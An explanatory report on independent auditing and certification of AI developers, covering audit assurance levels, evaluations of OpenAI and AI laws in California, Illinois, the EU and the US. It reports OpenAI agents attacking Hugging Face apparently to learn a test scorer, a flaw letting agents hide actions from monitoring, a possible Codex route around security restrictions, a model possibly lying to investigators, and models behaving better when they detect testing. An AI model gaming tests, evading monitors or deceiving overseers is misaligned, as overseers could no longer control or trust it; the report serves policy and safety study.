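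At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests and checking that the model being examined is the one customers use. Neither level is likely to expose deliberate deception, so a company as determined to deceive as PIP, the breast implant maker, could probably pass both.

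The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An auditor may correctly find that the public product is well protected without ever seeing an internal version with fewer protections. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat such a finding as a verdict on the whole company, and the gap in Anthropic's classifiers is a good example. They want auditors to examine a company's models and also how it uses its computers and makes decisions.

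In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has. The paper expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if heavy investment began soon. Several of its authors work for assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain if developers bought more audits. They also know better than most people what developers let outsiders see.

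In an example from Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 auditor concludes that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A hospital manager could easily take this to mean that the system can't help with such attacks.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had to make sense of more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. If they had divided the messages among themselves and only read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven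 seconds per message.

They therefore had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The credits alone were worth as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole AAL-1 assessment would cost. A version of the same model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" and said that the AI's analyses often left out key details, or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

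Outsiders still learned much more from METR's August report than they could have from the public product. METR reported that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The number of messages is fairly certain if OpenAI handed over complete logs, because people can count the messages in them. The agents' motives are less certain, because the investigators relied on an unreliable reader to interpret so much of the material.

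OpenAI's free credits do not seem to have led to a favorable report. But an investigator who needs $400,000 from the company under investigation can do only as much work as that company is willing to fund. Most non-profits could not replace that sum at short notice if the company refused.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood also tried deeper access that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

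In three weeks, two people with good access found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get round security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. Someone testing OpenAI's public products from outside could hardly have found the first flaw. That such a small team found it is probably the best evidence so far that access matters more than team size. A certifier who had called OpenAI's monitoring sound on 20 July would have been wrong.

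OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed. A buyer therefore knows that the monitoring had serious flaws in July, but must rely on OpenAI's claim that it fixed them.

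### What OpenAI agreed to in November

The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are more ambitious. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* uses "embedded" for assessors who work inside the company. Each agreement covers a different task and has its own terms.

| Assessor | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
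| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, probably, test its monitoring again | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

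Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They also get selected internal tests, many records of past test runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each team member.

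Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This exception is awkward because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test, not a product on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that testing a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, so people outside the management will read them, but buyers will not.

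Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a useful protection that lets Apollo explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Under the terms as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. METR and Redwood did not have that freedom in the summer.

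Goodfire's role is harder to call an assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, though it may still make the models safer. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire is fairly close to what ISO/IEC would count as a first party.

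### Is this the access OpenAI promised?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Von Arx complained that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

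Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has given each assessor different terms. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the magazine describes match those the assessors published.

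OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

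Some of the restrictions are easy to defend. AI companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times, and several of these assessors study more than one developer. Confidentiality explains the approved list less well, since an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement could presumably keep what any employee says secret. The list could also keep assessors from learning what to ask about, as happened to the FAA with Boeing. These concerns are not reason enough to dismiss the agreements, since no law forced OpenAI to offer them and the assessors can report what it refused. But until the reports appear, buyers have evidence only that a check is planned.

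### Three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) confirms the dismissals, which The Wall Street Journal first reported. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or done. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of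 its intellectual property, according to NPR's account, carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers had admitted in their open letter, and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not say publicly what the breach was, so outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

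The dismissals are a problem for assessors even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who saw METR's main contact escorted out of the building may well tell the next assessor as little as possible. The researchers warned of this effect on their former colleagues, and also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. That has not happened, since METR was among the four assessors in November.

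### How an unsafe system can still pass

Better access would not remove every obstacle, because the tests themselves have limits. Each limit affects f, the false-pass rate, differently.

Some models can detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid "covert actions", such as lying or deliberately withholding information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes how the researchers then edited that reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed the remarks about a test and decreased when they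 added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

The study used artificial situations and models that are now old, so its percentages do not apply to the hospital's system. But in a September 2026 post, Apollo still gave models' awareness of being tested as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

Unsafe systems that recognise a test can greatly raise its false-pass rate, f. A test that catches 80% of unsafe systems has an f of 0.20, but if half of all unsafe systems recognise the test and behave perfectly during it, f rises to 0.60. In the earlier example, where 90% of products were safe, belief that a product is safe after it passes would then be about 0.93 instead of 0.98. Running the test a second time lowers f only to 0.52, even if the second result is independent for the systems that don't recognise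 the test, because the other half pass every time.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues report problems with the quality of the standard tests (benchmarks) that many assessments use, and with models that have seen the questions in training. A model that has memorised answers about pathogens looks more dangerous than it is, which makes the certifier refuse safe products but does not raise f. However, f rises when a model looks safer than it is because it has learned to refuse the exact requests in a safety test.

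A test can also be too hard. If it contains only problems far beyond what a novice would need solved, a model that could help the novice may still fail, and the certifier will wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. The Frontier Model Forum tells reviewers to look for this and for the opposite fault, a test too easy to give any warning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot that answers a user's questions. A model that passes such a test may still misbehave when it works alone for hours with access to other computers.

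Even a good test shows only what the model did with the methods the assessor tried. At AAL-1, an auditor can't detect abilities that take great skill to bring out. A criminal group with more time may find them later, so brief tests tend to raise f, especially for the most capable models.

Finally, developers frequently update models after an assessment without giving assessors a chance to look again. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Such updates do not alter f on the day of the test, but the certificate becomes less reliable afterwards. If there is a 1% chance each month that an update makes a safe system unsafe, a buyer who was 97.7% confident at first should be only about 87% confident a year later. METR and Redwood faced this problem when they assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, because the company was already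 expanding it.

### Who could do the work?

There seems to be no reliable count of people or organisations able to assess a frontier developer. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few such organisations existed. Small teams have carried out the known assessments. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, two reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, and Apollo's team had six.

Few people have all the skills needed to evaluate an AI developer's safety claims. In guidelines cited by Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues say a proper evaluation may need experts in subjects as different as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health. They also want someone to examine the incentives inside the company. A small non-profit would probably have to hire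 other firms for much of this work, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do so at the higher levels.

Money seems to be less of an obstacle for developers than the shortage of assessors. OpenAI reportedly considered paying $5 billion for Goodfire, enough to buy about 5,000 AAL-2 assessments at the lowest estimated price. But there are far too few people to carry out that many assessments, and assessors compete with developers for the same specialists. Money is more of an obstacle for the assessors themselves, since METR's largest investigation this year relied on OpenAI's credits.

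There are so few developers to assess that each assessor also has a lot to lose by annoying one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI evaluators, told the station she hears this from assessors: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Outside testing is risky as well as scarce. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, ran hacking exercises on systems it meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, which let the models reach the public internet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to another ITPro report that traces incidents at Meta and Anthropic to Irregular's mistakes. Assessors of the most capable models therefore have to be able to contain them, which is a different skill from judging whether they are safe.

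## Which laws create certifiers for AI, and what is their certificate worth?

METR, Apollo Research and the other groups that examined OpenAI in 2026 needed only OpenAI's permission. No government had accredited them, and their findings had no special standing in court. Legislators have started to change this. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, and the EU has extended its system of notified bodies to some uses of AI. These laws differ in what the auditor must check, and at least as much in what a developer gains from a favourable report.

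### An injured patient and a changing bill

Suppose the hospital's AI system leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient is badly hurt. She sues the maker for negligence, claiming it ignored its own testers' warnings about missing allergies. In California, how much a certificate would help the maker depends on the version of Senate Bill 813 (SB 813).

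A March 2025 amendment to California's SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified system hurt someone, its maker could defeat the claim by proving that the system was certified at the time, even if the maker had been careless. This affirmative defence would not apply to claims of intentional misconduct.

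The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), called this "near total immunity". It noted that the defence also protected whoever used the system, so the patient might not have been able to sue the hospital either. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts it on the road anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Companies would also have had a reason not to investigate a certified product, in case what they learned made their conduct look intentional.

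Under such a rule, a certifier's mistakes do much more harm. Suppose 100 patients have good claims against careless makers that had all applied for certificates. With a false-pass rate of 0.20, 20 patients would get nothing, and with a rate of 0.80, 80 would. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of bodies were qualified.

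In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the patient introduced admissible evidence to the contrary. The presumption covered only the developer, so the hospital would again have no such protection.

This was probably only a small benefit for the maker. Someone who sues for negligence in California has to prove that the other side was careless, even without a presumption. California law has two kinds of presumption. The weaker kind disappears once the other side produces evidence that could support the opposite finding, while the stronger kind requires the other side to prove the opposite. The wording McNerney accepted resembles the weaker kind. An email in which a tester reported missing allergies would probably have overcome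 it, and a patient with no evidence of carelessness would have lost anyway. The presumption might have mattered early in the case, before the patient had obtained the maker's records. It was far weaker than the presumption that protects an American patent.

Later versions dropped the presumption altogether.

### What the governor signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, so reports from August that it had failed are out of date. Under section 8898.4(b), if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury can therefore hear about the audit and decide how much it counts. The person suing still has to prove carelessness, as they would have without the law.

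Justice Ginsburg said most states treat compliance with regulations in much this way, and California's courts might have done the same without the clause. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, told the Senate committee in 2025 that a company could already argue that following a good standard met its duty of care. The clause probably makes it harder for a judge to exclude an audit from the trial.

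The wording is less favourable to makers than it may look. It refers only to the fact that somebody performed an audit, not to the result, so the patient can use an audit that found problems. If the auditor had warned the maker about missing allergies, the report might be her best evidence.

The audit may also have had little to do with her injury. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft defined it as a check on whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final definition, an auditor could do everything the law requires without finding out how often the system omits an allergy.

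It is unclear which audits qualify. The clause covers those that follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but the chapter is mostly about choosing auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) analysed the bill's July version, which would have created a commission to publish standards for AI systems. One level would have covered compliance with state law, and a higher level systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The objection was fair, but the final law removed the commission without giving anyone else a clear duty to write those standards. The Government Operations Agency, which now runs the scheme, only has to identify and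 consider existing standards.

SB 813 creates a system of accreditation. The agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether they employ competent staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example for misleading statements or lapses in cybersecurity. But the law does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it does not define any certificate for an IVO to issue.

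California has tried to prevent a false signal by requiring the agency to state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria does not amount to endorsing any AI system. But a hospital manager who reads "assessed by a California-designated IVO" in a brochure is unlikely to visit the website and see this disclaimer. The French disclaimer on patents, by contrast, appeared next to the word "patented".

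Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its funding. The report need not include the number of systems the IVO assessed or the number it found unsafe, so it will not help anyone estimate a false-pass rate. The 2025 bill was stricter in that it let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm.

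### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency before offering or conducting a covered AI audit in California, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. To register, an auditor provides its contact details, the state laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and its standard procedures.

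Nothing on this list seems to require the agency to test the auditor's competence. Yet registered auditors must clearly display their registration number in advertisements for covered audits. The number makes them easier to trace, but it may also make them look better than they are, as the "FDA registration certificate" did for mask makers.

The independence rules are more substantial. An auditor may not take on a company if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, had material responsibility at that company for the subject of the audit. Because the same few specialists move between developers and assessors, this could exclude some of the people who know the systems best, though only for a year. Licensed accountants and accounting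 firms automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules.

The rules on reports may be more useful to buyers than the register. An auditor's report must describe the scope, results and limitations of the audit, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for ten years. A hospital that persuaded the maker to share the report would learn what the audit did not cover, and an injured patient's lawyers could ask for it years later.

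The agency can investigate violations, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the attorney general, but it will first need to learn of bad audits. The 2025 text summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* called for a way to report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website, which is sensible because bad audits are rarely noticed.

### Earlier deadlines and a tougher plan

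Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must publish its application requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. It must set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027, although some summaries give May for that too. A company that called itself a California-designated IVO in December 2026 would therefore have been claiming a status that did not yet exist. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order, which would return the IVO deadline to 1 January 2028.

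The order also asked the agency whether developers should have to host IVOs in their laboratories, submit their safety documents for independent verification, and build a "kill switch" that an IVO would test. The agency answered in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it published on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The report recommends a much stronger system than SB 813's. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give IVOs sufficient access, and regulators would receive the unredacted findings. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says that independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment.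 Under this system, an IVO might have seen the kind of internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The state could also order a developer to stop a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court.

Under further proposals listed by CalMatters, the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise, and would consider assigning IVOs to developers instead of letting developers choose. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. The report covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not help the patient with the allergy, but it does address the hospital's other worry, that somebody could use the system to grow a pathogen.

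None of this is binding, and California's legislators have often dropped compulsory independent audits from bills, including the one that became the state's main law on frontier AI. As of July 2026, no such requirement had become law in California, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The incidents of that summer may have changed enough minds to pass one, and Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report. Becerra may also support compulsory verification, but he promised quick action only on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

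### Annual audits in Illinois

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies power to check what the companies say. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs to strengthen the organisations that carry out evaluations.

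Illinois's SB 315 largely copies SB 53 but adds a compulsory audit. It covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has made senior staff responsible for them. It must also disclose its own conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the developer gives the public a high-level summary.

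This audit mainly shows that the developer followed its own rules, which may be weak. But Illinois requires every large developer to be audited, so it avoids the problem with TRUSTe's seal, which attracted the websites that most needed to look honest. Buyers would also learn about serious deviations if the summary mentioned them, and no careless developer would volunteer that information. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, perhaps because they already publish similar frameworks.

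Connecticut chose a pilot, which could show whether such verification is workable but gives buyers little to rely on in the meantime.

### A federal bill that asks a harder question

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create IVOs nationally and has two levels of review. A frontier developer counts as "large" if over three years it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year, a large developer would have to pay an outsider to audit whether it followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

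For "very large" developers, an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether the framework, governance, monitoring and remedies were adequate. A developer would count as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion, and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 3%. The bill sets the acceptable level of risk with a formula but leaves a private assessor to supply the numbers. People who would bear the risk without sharing the benefits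 might also reject the formula.

The bill holds certifiers more accountable for their mistakes than the California laws do. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the test, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, since an IVO that reported fifty problems could say it had warned about whichever one mattered. Readers would then struggle to find the serious ones.

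The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in mid-November, when Newsom was criticising Washington for failing to create any meaningful AI oversight. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 works much like the laws behind the CE mark. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and grading exams. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

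For most uses on the list, the provider does the assessment itself, without a notified body. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, but even there the provider can do its own assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards. AI inside a product that already needs a notified body is also high-risk, and the notified body generally checks the AI requirements along with the product's other requirements. The hospital's system would probably be in this group if its maker intended doctors to base treatment on the summaries, because EU law usually treats such software as a medical device of at least medium risk.

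As with toys, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies were late in writing the AI standards. Until the requirements apply, a CE mark on a product does not show that its AI meets them.

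The presumption binds authorities but does not protect the provider from claims by injured people. A separate EU directive on product liability, which member states had to put into their own laws by 9 December 2026, creates a presumption that favours the injured person. If a patient shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent her kind of injury, the court presumes the product was defective. A maker that obeyed the rules gets no matching presumption in its favour.

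General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under a separate part of the Act that has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. No notified body certifies these models. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers that follow the code are generally expected to use independent outside evaluators, unless they search properly and cannot find a qualified one. Few assessors exist, so some developers may well use this exception. TNW reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Such experts can warn the Commission about a dangerous model but do not certify models as safe.

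| Scheme | Who is covered | Voluntary or mandatory | What is attested | Who accredits | Who hires | Legal effect | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status | Voluntary | The auditor's expertise | Government Operations Agency | Usually the company assessed | An audit is relevant in court, not conclusive | Criteria due 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who conducts covered AI audits | Registration mandatory, audits not | The auditor has registered; its report covers a company's controls | The agency registers auditors without testing them | Usually the company audited | Unregistered auditors may not work | Register due 1 December 2027; compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
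| California's November 2026 proposals | Large frontier developers | Mandatory | Models meet state safety standards | State licence | Developer, or possibly the state | None yet | Needs legislation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large-model developers with revenue over $500 million | Mandatory | The developer complied with the law and its own framework | No special licence | Developer | State can read the report; public gets a summary | 2028 |
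| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large and very large frontier developers | Mandatory | Compliance; for very large developers, also adequate control of risk | Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Developer, for the compliance audit | None yet | Bill only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of listed uses and of AI in regulated products | Mandatory | The system meets the Act's requirements | EU states authorise notified bodies | Provider, where it needs a notified body | Needed for sale; presumption if standards are met | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
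| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Duties mandatory, code voluntary | No certificate | Nobody | Developer, if it uses outsiders | Commission can fine | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### Legal weight and depth of review

As with the FDA's reviews of devices and drugs, the legal weight of the AI schemes does not consistently match their depth.

Registration under AB 1405 ranks lowest on both scales, since it only allows an auditor to work and certifies nothing about any AI system. Connecticut's pilot also ranks near the bottom for now. Illinois requires a fairly deep examination of a narrow question and gives the developer no protection from lawsuits, which seems a reasonable match. The FRONTIER Act and California's November proposals would rank highest on both scales, but neither is law.

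SB 813 gives every qualifying audit the same modest status as "relevant" evidence, whether the auditor spent a year inside the developer's offices or a week reading its policies. A jury would need expert witnesses to tell the two audits apart, but this is tolerable because the jury may give a shallow audit no weight. The March 2025 version would have allowed a far worse mismatch between an audit's depth and its legal effect than any of the laws that passed, because the week of reading could have ended the patient's case if the certifier's approved plan had allowed so brief a check.

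Among the schemes that are law, the EU's high-risk rules have the widest gap between what the certification mark permits and what outsiders have checked. The CE mark will let a provider sell a system for screening job applicants throughout the EU, and authorities will presume that the system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, even if nobody outside the company has examined it. Authorities may later demand the technical documentation and fine the provider if the system does not comply. This is reasonable if bad results come to light, but a rejected applicant will seldom know that the software was at fault.

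METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring probably revealed more than a self-assessment would have, but it had no official status, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused to give them access.

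## What does it mean when a government tests a model itself?

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring with OpenAI's permission. Britain and the United States also have public bodies that test AI models, often before release. These bodies also depend on the developer's permission, and neither issues a certificate, but buyers can easily mistake a government test for government approval. In June 2026 the American government went beyond testing and restricted who could use two companies' newest models.

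### Testers who do not approve

The UK launched its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute tests new types of AI "so that we understand what each new model is capable of". Its pre-release tests cover misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards, according to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024). The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and it publishes only selected findings.

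In the same summary, the UK AI Security Institute says it does not intend its evaluations "to act as stamps for a 'safe' or 'unsafe' system". It intends them as early warnings. The institute is not a regulator and calls itself a "supplementary layer of oversight". This limit is sensible because testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model have not shown that nobody else could. The institute also describes model evaluation as a "new and rapidly evolving science".

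The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, and signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

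NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement mentions no standard that a model has to meet. Neither it nor the description of CAISI's work in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* warns against treating a test as a pass.

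The centre has published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models, so the centre can test them without a confidential agreement. A buyer may therefore learn more from the centre about a Chinese model than about an American one it examined more closely.

### From testing agreements to restricted releases

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings.

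On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that tells officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models and help choose "trusted partners" to use them early.

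The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30-day limit covers only the period before the release to partners, so the order doesn't limit how long the public might wait.

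The order sets a capability threshold but no pass mark. Its framework applies to very capable models whose developers choose to take part. The order does not specify how well the safeguards must work, what result should worry officials, or what happens if a developer ignores their findings. It also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the order, a developer did not have to meet any standard before releasing a model.

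Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate legal power, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, though older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

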